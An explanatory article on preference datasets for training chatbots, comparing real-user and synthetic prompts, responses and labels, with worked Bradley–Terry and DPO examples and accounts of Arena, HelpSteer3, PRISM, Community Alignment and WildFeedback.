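# Preference data from real users' instructions, compared with synthetic preference data

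## What is a preference dataset, and what makes one real or synthetic?

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between texts. Each entry contains an instruction to a language model, two responses to it, and a record of which response a person or an AI model preferred. Companies use these datasets to train chatbots, and researchers use them to study what people want from a chatbot and to test whether a model provides it. The datasets are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train a model using judgements of its answers. RLHF relies on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or an engaging story. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert counts this difference among the main reasons the approach works.

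The parts of an entry can come from very different sources. Some datasets start from real-user instructions, meaning prompts that people wrote for their own purposes while using a chatbot, and record those same people's choices. In others, one model invents the instruction and answers it twice, and a second model picks the better answer. Most datasets are mixtures, so "real" and "synthetic" describe the parts of a dataset better than the whole, though people in the field use the words as if every dataset were one or the other.

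### One pair in full

The pair below is condensed from *HelpSteer 3*, the public page for a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA released in March 2025.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a JavaScript program that takes a line of text from the keyboard and encrypts it: reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters inside each word, then put the first letter of each word between every two letters. Print the result and stop. Assume no more than 20 words. |
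| Response 1 (chosen) | A program with a short installation note. It refuses input of more than 20 words, reverses words and letters, and inserts a letter between every two, taking that letter from the already reversed word. |
| Response 2 (rejected) | A program that reverses words and letters but inserts nothing and never checks the length, followed by a long explanation in five numbered parts. |
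| Label | −2 on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to +3 (Response 2 much better). Three annotators gave −1, −3 and −2. |

Traced by hand with the input "the cat", Response 1 prints "ttatc eehet" and Response 2 prints "tac eht", which is the input backwards. If the user meant the first letter of the original word, the right output is "tcacc ethtt", and both programs fail. NVIDIA's page also prints three written assessments of Response 1. One annotator calls the choice of letter a mistake, another calls the code fully correct and blames the wording of the instruction, and the third wrongly says that the program never reverses the words. Yet all three scores in the comparison favour Response 1. "Chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the alternative. As Lambert points out, both responses in a pair can be wrong and a model can still learn from the label.

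In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the paper behind the dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how they combined several people's scores into one label. They asked three to five people to score each pair and kept the three scores that agreed best. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. The scores for this pair were −1, −3 and −2, which is just within the limit. Training usually discards the strength of the preference as well. The loader in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* checks only the sign of the score, so any negative score makes Response 1 the chosen one.

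Wang and colleagues took their coding instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered before April 2023. This instruction reads like a programming exercise that somebody pasted in. Two of 17 language models wrote the responses more than a year later. The data company Scale AI recruited annotators with software engineering experience to choose between them. The original user had no part in the judgement and presumably never saw either response.

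### How a pair trains a model

Write *x* for the instruction, *y*<sub>w</sub> for the chosen response (the winner) and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one. The older way to use the pair is to train a reward model, a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

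$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as it can. For each pair it lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives Response 1 a score of 1.2 and Response 2 a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that a judge will prefer Response 1, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotators had preferred Response 2, the same scores would have given their choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores harder, in the opposite direction. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), concludes that, in general, comparisons can reveal only differences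 in reward, never its absolute level.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly, subject to a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model, usually the chatbot as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their argument starts from the fact that the penalised problem has a known best solution, π. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward in terms of the model itself:

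$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is *Z*(*x*), the rescaling constant, which is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the instruction, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same instruction, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

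$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

If β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, the model gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected response about 0.37 times. The log-ratios differ by 3, which multiplied by β is 0.3. The sigmoid function σ turns this into 0.57, and the loss is 0.55. That is modestly below the 0.69 at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical and both log-ratios are zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's influence on the model shrinks as the model comes to rank it correctly, here from 0.50 to 0.43. They report that a cruder version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

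When two responses tie with a score of zero, NVIDIA's loader enters Response 1 as both chosen and rejected. The two log-ratios in the DPO formula then always cancel, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the model learns nothing from the pair.

Neither loss contains a term for the source of the data. Each choice enters as an ordered pair of responses, whether it came from the person who wrote the instruction, a paid annotator or another language model. Any difference between models trained on real and synthetic data must therefore come from the instructions, responses and choices in the dataset.

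### Responses from the model itself or from another

DPO changes the probability of particular pieces of text, so it matters whether the model would ever have produced them. A response is on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy if another model did. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely than reinforcement learning theorists do, to include responses from the current family of models. Rafailov and colleagues have the reference model generate both responses in each pair. When a public dataset's responses come from a model the developer doesn't have, they suggest first training the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch.

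Lambert treats on-policy data as particularly important for effective training but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". The evidence is mixed. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs from users' conversations with ChatGPT in two versions. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses and ChatGPT's original replies served as the rejected ones. In the other, the model in training wrote both. They then trained three small models on each version and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer, here with a correction for length. The win rate of Alibaba's Qwen 2 rose from 28.7% to 42.6% with its own responses and to 39.4% with GPT-4's. Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 29.0% with its own responses and to 34.9% with GPT-4's, and Meta's LLaMA 3 also did better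 with GPT-4's. These results show that responses from a stronger model can help more than on-policy ones. They don't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because a GPT-4 judge may well favour models that have learned to write like GPT-4, and GPT-4 was also better than the small models at writing what the user had asked for.

### Three distributions, each real or synthetic

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, give a compact description of how any preference dataset comes about. For a prompt *p*, responses *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, and a label *y*, they write

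$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Each example in a preference dataset is made by sampling a prompt, then two responses to that prompt, then a label given all three texts. A person or a machine can do each step, and switching between them at one step doesn't change how the other steps work.

Some human-written prompts are written at researchers' request, so sorting prompts only by whether a person or a machine wrote them is too coarse. People wrote the prompts in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with 21 language models, but the researchers had recruited them and told them to start conversations that touched on their values. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, generated synthetic prompts by giving a language model a randomly drawn persona and having it write what such a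 person might ask.

The responses in a preference dataset limit what it can measure. If both responses in every pair take a secular outlook, or both take a traditional one, the labels can't show which outlook people prefer, however many there are. Movva and colleagues illustrate this by comparing PRISM with Community Alignment, a dataset whose participants had the same instruction. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. For Community Alignment, a single model was prompted to write four responses expressing diverse values, and these differ in substance, such as whether they mention the environment.

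The label can come from the author of the prompt, from another person, from an LLM judge (a language model that picks the better response) or from a formula. The clearest case of people labelling responses to their own prompts is Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote. In July 2025 LMArena, the company behind the site, released 140,000 votes, in which voters could also choose a tie or say that both responses were bad (LMArena, 2025). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the data, describes the voters as judging replies to prompts they wrote themselves. Liu and colleagues describe the move to an LLM judge as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with an AI's approximation of it, which changes only the last factor. A simulated annotator instead generates labels with the Bradley–Terry formula.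 The researcher fixes a reward function in advance and draws labels from the probabilities the formula gives, so that a response worth 1.2 beats one worth 0.4 in 69% of draws. Because the researcher chose the reward function, the "true" preference is known exactly, which is never the case with people.

| Dataset | Who wrote the instruction | Who wrote the responses | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
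| Arena | Visitors, for their own purposes | Two unnamed models | The same visitor |
| WildFeedback | ChatGPT users, for their own purposes | ChatGPT and GPT-4, or the model in training | Nobody directly: GPT-4 infers the preference from the user's next message |
| HelpSteer3 | ChatGPT users, for their own purposes | 17 models | Recruited annotators |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers, to order | Anthropic's early models | The same crowdworker |
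| PRISM | Recruited participants, to order | 21 models | The same participant |
| UltraFeedback | Mixed: existing collections of instructions | Several models, four responses per prompt | GPT-4, by rating |
| Helpfulness set of Banerjee and colleagues | A model playing a persona | The same model, sampled twice | Another model, by majority of 32 votes |
| Simulated-annotator sets (a design, not one dataset) | Varies | Usually a model | A fixed reward function |

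Models wrote nearly all the responses in preference datasets, including datasets that people describe as human. Two exceptions are OpenAssistant Conversations (2023), for which volunteers wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit comments. In current practice, though, the choice of which models to sample is a technical one, and the argument over real and synthetic data is about the prompts and the preference labels.

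Those two columns differ more often than the usual terms suggest. Banerjee and colleagues group HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 together as human data, which is a fair description of the labels. But paid crowdworkers wrote the HH-RLHF prompts, while ChatGPT users wrote the HelpSteer3 prompts for their own purposes. WildFeedback takes both its instructions and its signs of dissatisfaction from real users, but no user compared the two responses in a pair. In the GPT-4 version the user saw only the response they disliked, and in the on-policy version they saw neither, so Shi and colleagues' term for their pairs, "semi-synthetic", is about right.

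### From paid annotators to AI labels and public chats

The first preference data came from paid human annotators. OpenAI published comparisons of summaries in 2020, and in 2022 its InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF applied the same approach to general instructions. Because human labels were expensive, developers soon began using models to provide them. Also in 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model choose between responses according to a list of written principles, and in October 2023 UltraFeedback used GPT-4 to label a large public dataset. Over the same period, chatbots gained enough users to become a source of data. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) made public 33,000 conversations with users' votes, three months after the site opened. It cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 model, none of which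 outsiders could use. WildChat, which collected a million ChatGPT conversations up to April 2024, then supplied instructions for both WildFeedback and HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preferences in the newest models is unknown.

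## How are users' direct comparisons collected?

The most direct way to learn which of two answers a user prefers is to show the user both and ask. The website Arena does this on the largest scale. Researchers at UC Berkeley and two other universities opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

### A vote on Arena

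Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted varied ones that represent real use. Visitors can vote at once or keep chatting with the same two unnamed models until one seems better. They can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count towards the rankings. An answer can also reveal which model wrote it, so Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker.

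The site favours pairs of models whose result is still uncertain, which mostly means models of similar strength. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. They correct for this uneven sampling when they compute the ranking, by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. A developer who trains on the raw votes doesn't make this correction, so the training data contains more closely matched pairs than random pairing would produce.

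In May 2025 the site began letting visitors continue a conversation after voting. It draws two new models for the next turn and, according to LMArena's description that July, gives both the winning answer as the previous turn. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, still describes a new pair of models after every vote, though the FAQ warns that earlier context may not carry over.

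From the second vote onwards, each model usually continues a conversation that a different model began, so later votes, unlike the first, also reflect how well a model does this. This affects the results. LMArena found that all of Google's Gemini models scored lower once it counted later votes, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. For the two Gemini models it examined, the fall was smaller when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model.

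### What a row records

Each row of the July 2025 release is one vote. LMArena lists these as the key fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| id | An identifier for the vote |
| model_a, model_b | The names of the two models |
| winner | model_a, model_b, tie or both_bad |
| evaluation_session_id | An identifier shared by all votes in one continuous conversation |
| evaluation_order | The vote's place in that session, starting at 1 |
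| conversation_a, conversation_b | The exchange under judgement, as it appeared on each side |
| full_conversation | The whole session so far, with earlier prompts and answers |
| conv_metadata | Counts of tokens and formatting marks, for separating style from content |
| category_tag | Tags such as maths, creative writing, hard prompt or instruction following |
| is_code | Whether the conversation involves code |

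The visitor supplied only the messages and the vote. A language model assigned the category tags, and the choice of model affects them. When LMArena switched from a Llama model to a stricter DeepSeek model, the share of prompts tagged as instruction following dropped sharply.

LMSYS noted at the time that the 2023 release also had an anonymised user ID and a timestamp. The 2025 list has a session identifier but no user identifier, so a researcher can link votes from the same conversation but not conversations from the same person.

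Sources report different sizes for the release. LMArena puts it at 140,000. Hugging Face, which hosts the file, lists 136,000 rows, and Stanford AIMS Lab counts 128,287 items from 53 models. Filtering and rounding probably account for the differences.

### From votes to preference pairs

A row like this isn't yet a preference pair. The five rows below are invented but follow the release's format and the rules for follow-up turns.

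| Row | Session | Order | New message | Winner | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 1 | Plan three days in Lisbon | model_a | A's plan over B's |
| 2 | P | 2 | Make it cheaper | model_b | B's plan over A's |
| 3 | Q | 1 | Can I reheat rice? | tie | None |
| 4 | Q | 2 | How long does it keep? | model_a | Doubtful |
| 5 | R | 1 | Why does this script crash? | both_bad | None |

In row 1, the message is the instruction *x*, A's plan is the chosen response and B's is the rejected one. In row 2, the instruction consists of the first message, the chosen plan from row 1 and the request to make it cheaper, because both new models received all of that as input.

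Rows 3 and 5 yield no training data because the Bradley–Terry formula needs a winner. Other collections lose data in the same way. Wang and colleagues publish their ties but leave them out when they train reward models, and they remove a pair if even one annotator calls both responses invalid. Discarding "both bad" votes loses more than discarding ties, because "both bad" is the only one of Arena's four votes that carries information about absolute quality. These votes are also easy to convert wrongly. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a "both bad" as 0, so anyone who built pairs from those scores alone would record row 5 as a win for one of two answers that the visitor had rejected.

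Row 4 has a winner but isn't a proper pair. Both training losses assume that the two responses follow the same *x*, but row 3 was a tie, so model A continued from one answer about rice and model B from another. The same problem arises when a visitor exchanges several messages with both models before voting, since the two conversations diverge after the first answer. Dropping such rows is safest. Conversations in the data that Chiang and colleagues describe averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes don't have this problem.

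Five votes have produced two clean pairs, and both come from one person planning one trip, so they reflect the same taste and aren't independent evidence. The instruction in row 2 also contains the winning answer from row 1. If a random split puts row 1 in the training set and row 2 in the test set, the model has already seen part of its test. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, avoid this with other datasets by keeping all of a person's pairs on the same side of the split. With Arena's data, the nearest equivalent is to split by session. About 70% of its votes are the first in their session, or roughly 1.4 votes per session, but the longest session had 118. LMArena counted only the first vote in each session for its own statistics on recent prompts.

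Collections that offer more than two answers have the opposite problem, because one judgement turns into several pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues obtained 137,000 pairs from 45,800 turns in which a person picked one of four answers. Each choice gives three pairs, matching the chosen answer with each of the others, but doesn't show how the other three rank. If people score all four answers instead, a turn can yield up to six pairs.

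### What Arena has made public

The 33,000 conversations released in July 2023 came from more than 13,000 users and 20 models. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, and Chiang and colleagues promised to publish more than 100,000 of them. A related collection, *VisionArena*, contains 230,000 conversations with models that accept images.

The July 2025 release appears to be the latest for text, as none of Arena's research posts from November 2025 to November 2026 announces another. Arena did release a large dataset in April 2026, but it contains leaderboard history, with no conversations or votes. By June 2026 the site had grown to more than 82 million votes across all its categories, by Arena's count, so the July 2025 release amounts to about one vote in 600. The remaining votes have commercial value because Arena sells evaluations to model developers,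 and it tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with those developers. In October 2026 Arena described training image generators on 5 million votes.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a public site with the same blind design, where the French government collects newer votes from real users. By 7 February 2026, people had written over 600,000 prompts and cast 250,000 votes on the site, and about 89% of the data was in French. The project has published its conversations, votes and reactions under open licences.

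### Paying people to write or to choose

Arena's visitors ask their own questions and receive only free answers in return. The prompts are therefore real but not representative, since Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers. The main alternatives all pay someone, though for different things.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected prompts on subjects where people disagree by paying participants £9 an hour to hold six conversations each: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. In the first turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number. The highest-scoring model then continued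 alone, giving two answers per turn. The researchers told every model to keep its answers to 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. This limit helps the comparison but makes the conversations less like ordinary chatbot use.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which people chose one of four answers, first to prompts the researchers supplied and then to prompts of their own. A supplied prompt isn't a real request, but many people can judge the same answers to it. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so their disagreement is directly visible. On Arena, hardly any prompt comes up twice with different pairs of models.

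The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF chose between two answers at every turn of a conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes two versions of the task. In one, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. Developers who use these choices to train a harmless model therefore treat the picked answer as the rejected one. The more harmful answer also became part of the conversation, which pulled the rest of the exchange towards worse behaviour. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers pick the better answer.

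HelpSteer3 pays people only to judge responses, and takes its prompts from real users. The programming and non-English prompts come from ShareGPT, and the general and scientific ones come from WildChat. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, Wang and colleagues replaced its earlier answers in longer conversations with new ones from other models, but left the user's later messages unchanged. A complaint that an answer is too long may therefore follow an answer that is already short.

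Whether the labels are any good is harder to establish than the published figures suggest:

| Collection | Test of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Agreement of voters with graduate students who checked facts | 73–83% |
| HelpSteer3 | Weighted kappa between annotators (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.89 |
| HH-RLHF | Agreement of crowdworkers with Anthropic's researchers | About 63% |

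The three results measure different things. Wang and colleagues hired people with relevant degrees or work experience, let them search the web and forbade them to use language models, but also attribute the 0.89 partly to dropping outlying scores and the most disputed pairs. Chiang and colleagues tested 160 votes in which GPT-4 Turbo faced one of two weaker models. Most Arena contests are presumably closer and harder to judge. The graduate students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between this and their agreement with voters to voters who missed factual errors. The 63% for HH-RLHF comes from about 320 examples, for which guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues had selected workers for how well they wrote, not how well they chose between answers, and the workers often preferred answers with dead links even though the instructions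 said that lying isn't helpful.

Agreement with an expert is also an incomplete test of a preference, because the person who asked the question knows what they meant by it. The annotators who judged the encryption program from HelpSteer3 had to guess which "first letter" the user had in mind, and they disagreed. Arena visitors may miss a bug, but they don't have to guess the intention because they wrote the question themselves.

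Paid collections do much better at recording who made each choice.

| Collection | Comparisons | People choosing | Known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, July 2025 | About 136,000 | Not stated | Session only |
| PRISM | 27,172 turns | 1,500 | Detailed survey linked to every rating |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 in five countries | Demographic details linked to every choice |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | Over 6,400 from 77 countries or regions | Specialist qualifications, checked at hiring |
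| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115, by Zhang and colleagues' count | US-based for the most part; choices not linked to individuals |

The number of annotators can be misleading, because a few of them may produce most of the data. When Bai and colleagues first vetted their crowdworkers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. In HelpSteer3, ratings also seem to depend on which company employed the annotators. Scale AI's annotators mostly rated one response as clearly better, while those at Translated, which handled languages other than English, tended to rate the responses as tied or nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies train their staff differently, but easier prompts could also explain the difference.

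Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to show that it matters who chooses. They drew panels from its participants, let each panel pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited other people. Panels of 100 American men picked models that suited the American sample as a whole less well than those picked by representative panels of the same size. The researchers also ranked models on PRISM and Chatbot Arena data, using one method for both, and OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM. They suggest that differences in topics, people or incentives might explain this. Arena's data isn't enough to identify the cause, because too little is known about the voters. PRISM is limited too, because all its participants spoke English and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

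### How the choice of answers limits what people can reveal

PRISM uses 21 models to vary the answers. This works well for comparing models but badly for learning about values, because the models tend to share the same outlook.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. When 15,000 people in five countries chose among answers written to represent different positions, their scores spread widely over both scales. The researchers then had 21 current models answer the same 60 everyday prompts. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular and self-expressive ends of the scales, and their range covered only 41% of the people's scores.

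Drawing more answers from the same model is a poor remedy. If each answer has probability *p* of expressing a traditional outlook, the chance that a set of *n* independent answers contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Zhang and colleagues found a traditional answer in only 15% of sets of four, averaged over models. If *p*, the chance that a single answer is traditional, were the same for every prompt and model, it would be about 4%, and reaching 60% would take 23 answers per prompt, more than anyone will read before voting. They reached 60% with sets of four by using Community Alignment's method, in which one model writes all the differing answers at once. They call this negatively correlated sampling because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

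To find out whether this helps training, they built three datasets from the same PRISM prompts. The first used four independent answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the second used PRISM's original answers from its 21 models, and the third used four deliberately different answers from Llama. GPT-4o played a person with a fixed preference, such as one for traditional values, and labelled all three. The researchers then trained models on each dataset, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's. A rate of 50% means that training made no difference. After DPO, the smaller of two Llama models scored 49% with the first dataset, 56% with PRISM's answers and 81% with the varied ones. The pattern was similar for the larger model.

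This is strong evidence that the answers were the limiting factor, since the prompts and the judge stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about people, because the person GPT-4o simulated cared about only one value, whereas real participants also respond to accuracy, tone and length. Deliberately varied answers also have a drawback, because they show which outlook someone prefers but not which of two ordinary models would serve that person better. The published Community Alignment data partly allows for this, since in the first turn of each conversation three of the four answers are deliberately varied and the fourth is Llama's default.

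The method of sampling also determines which shortcuts a reward model can learn. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models repeatedly on different subsets of PRISM and Community Alignment, then compared their accuracy on pairs they had and hadn't seen. With PRISM, the strongest predictor of the reward models' performance was which models had written the two answers. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular models, and did badly on unseen pairs in which someone preferred an unpopular model's answer. Reward models trained on Community Alignment couldn't learn this shortcut, because one model wrote every answer, but they did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in those people's topics or command of English, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which Zhang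 and colleagues had held to bring in people with less education.

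## How are preferred and rejected responses drawn from ordinary chat logs?

Most chatbot users never vote on the answers they get. They read an answer and then ask for a change, turn to something else or leave. A chat log contains no preference labels, so a researcher who wants preference pairs has to infer what the user thought of an answer from the user's next message. Researchers call such signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction implicit feedback.

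### Two large public logs

Most public work of this kind uses one of two collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the first, *WildChat*, by offering people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for consent to collect their conversations anonymously. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 1,039,785 conversations in the main release, dated April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each conversation comes with the time, the user's country and state, and a hashed IP address, which lets researchers guess which conversations came from the same person.

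A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but data from its last year should be used with care. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses whose activity doesn't look like people chatting, and it excludes everything from September 2024 onwards.

The second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, holds a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. The Chatbot Arena team gathered them from its site and from a demonstration page for its Vicuna model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, stress that people wrote the questions and knew they were talking to a language model. Some users also voted, but the release doesn't include their votes. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that each conversation comes with a model name, a language tag, moderation results and a flag for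 removed personal data. The conversations come from as many as 210,000 internet addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), but have less metadata than WildChat provides. The English conversations average only 1.9 user messages, which leaves users little room to react to an answer.

People also used the two services for different purposes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe WildChat's users as doing everyday tasks and LMSYS-Chat-1M's users as evaluating models, often with odd or ill-defined requests.

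### Turning a complaint into a pair

Shi and colleagues built WildFeedback from WildChat's multi-turn conversations, because users can react to a response only in a later message. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler, get four polite paragraphs, and reply, "Too long, and say it's been out since Monday."

| Step | Source | In the example |
|---|---|---|
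| Find a reaction | GPT-4 | It marks the reply as dissatisfied, with a request for revision |
| Summarise the user's wishes | GPT-4 | The user wants a short email that says when the boiler failed |
| Take the instruction | The log | The request for an email, with any earlier conversation |
| Take the rejected response | The log | ChatGPT's four paragraphs |
| Write the chosen response | GPT-4, given the summary and told to be safe | Three sentences that mention Monday |

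In the first step, GPT-4o checks each user message against nine criteria for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. Shi and colleagues adapted the criteria from earlier work, in which GPT-4 derived them from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Signs of satisfaction include thanks, praise, following the chatbot's advice, joking with it, and saying that an answer is getting better. Signs of dissatisfaction include asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error, objecting to the style, wanting more detail, and implying that the answer missed the point. When people applied the criteria to a sample, requests for revision accounted for half of the dissatisfaction and factual errors for 19%. The revision criterion also covers users who keep asking similar questions, so some messages counted as dissatisfaction may only reflect a change of mind.

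GPT-4 found satisfaction in 5,447 of 148,715 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582. Shi and colleagues say that about 12.8% of conversations contain one of these signals. That figure adds the two groups together, so the true share is lower if some conversations contain both. The process produced 20,281 pairs.

The pairs are half synthetic, because GPT-4 classified the reply as a complaint, inferred what the person wanted and wrote the chosen answer. The instruction in the training pair stops before the user's reply, so in this example it doesn't mention Monday, and training rewards the model for including a detail that it couldn't have inferred.

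Four experts labelled 50 conversations to check GPT-4's classifications. GPT-4's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, close to the experts' agreement with one another (0.70 and 0.54). The experts agreed with 83% of GPT-4's dissatisfaction labels, but GPT-4 missed 52% of the messages they labelled dissatisfied. False alarms matter more than misses when building pairs, because a miss only leaves out a possible pair, while a false alarm turns an acceptable answer into a rejected one. The 83% may be too high for the whole log, because false alarms usually make up a larger share of what a classifier finds when complaints are rarer. The published accuracy figures imply that the experts saw dissatisfaction in about 30% of the messages in their sample, whereas GPT-4 found it in only 4% of all messages.

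In the on-policy version, the model being trained writes both answers but gets the summary of the user's wishes only when writing the chosen one. Small models use the summary poorly. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers in 500 pairs, using the user's wishes as a checklist. It preferred the chosen answer over 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written it, but only about half the time when a small model had. They therefore discarded the small-model pairs that failed this check, which left 9,194 to 11,509 pairs per model. They kept every pair in the GPT-4 version, including those that would have failed.

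### WildFeedback against UltraFeedback

Shi and colleagues compared their data with UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4 rather than users. They trained three small models on each dataset, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. The researchers generated new responses for UltraFeedback because the original ones came from outdated models. Either GPT-4 wrote two answers to each prompt or the model in training wrote five, and GPT-4 picked the best. In each cell below, the first score is for WildFeedback and the second is for UltraFeedback, with UltraFeedback's wins in bold. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 mostly technical requests, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 short questions scored out of ten. The other columns are percentages.

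| Model and author of the responses | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, own | 29.0 / 27.2 | 27.1 / 25.9 | 30.1 / 28.7 | 7.42 / 7.40 |
| Phi 3, GPT-4 | 34.9 / 32.5 | 36.6 / **38.4** | 32.4 / 30.5 | 7.75 / 7.68 |
| LLaMA 3, own | 30.1 / 28.8 | 29.6 / **34.1** | 22.1 / 20.2 | 7.15 / 7.04 |
| LLaMA 3, GPT-4 | 34.2 / 32.2 | 42.8 / **43.2** | 32.9 / 32.6 | 7.57 / 7.49 |
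| Qwen 2, own | 42.6 / 38.3 | 34.4 / 34.2 | 36.1 / 29.2 | 8.02 / 7.72 |
| Qwen 2, GPT-4 | 39.4 / **40.6** | 33.5 / 32.5 | 27.9 / 27.6 | 7.60 / **7.66** |

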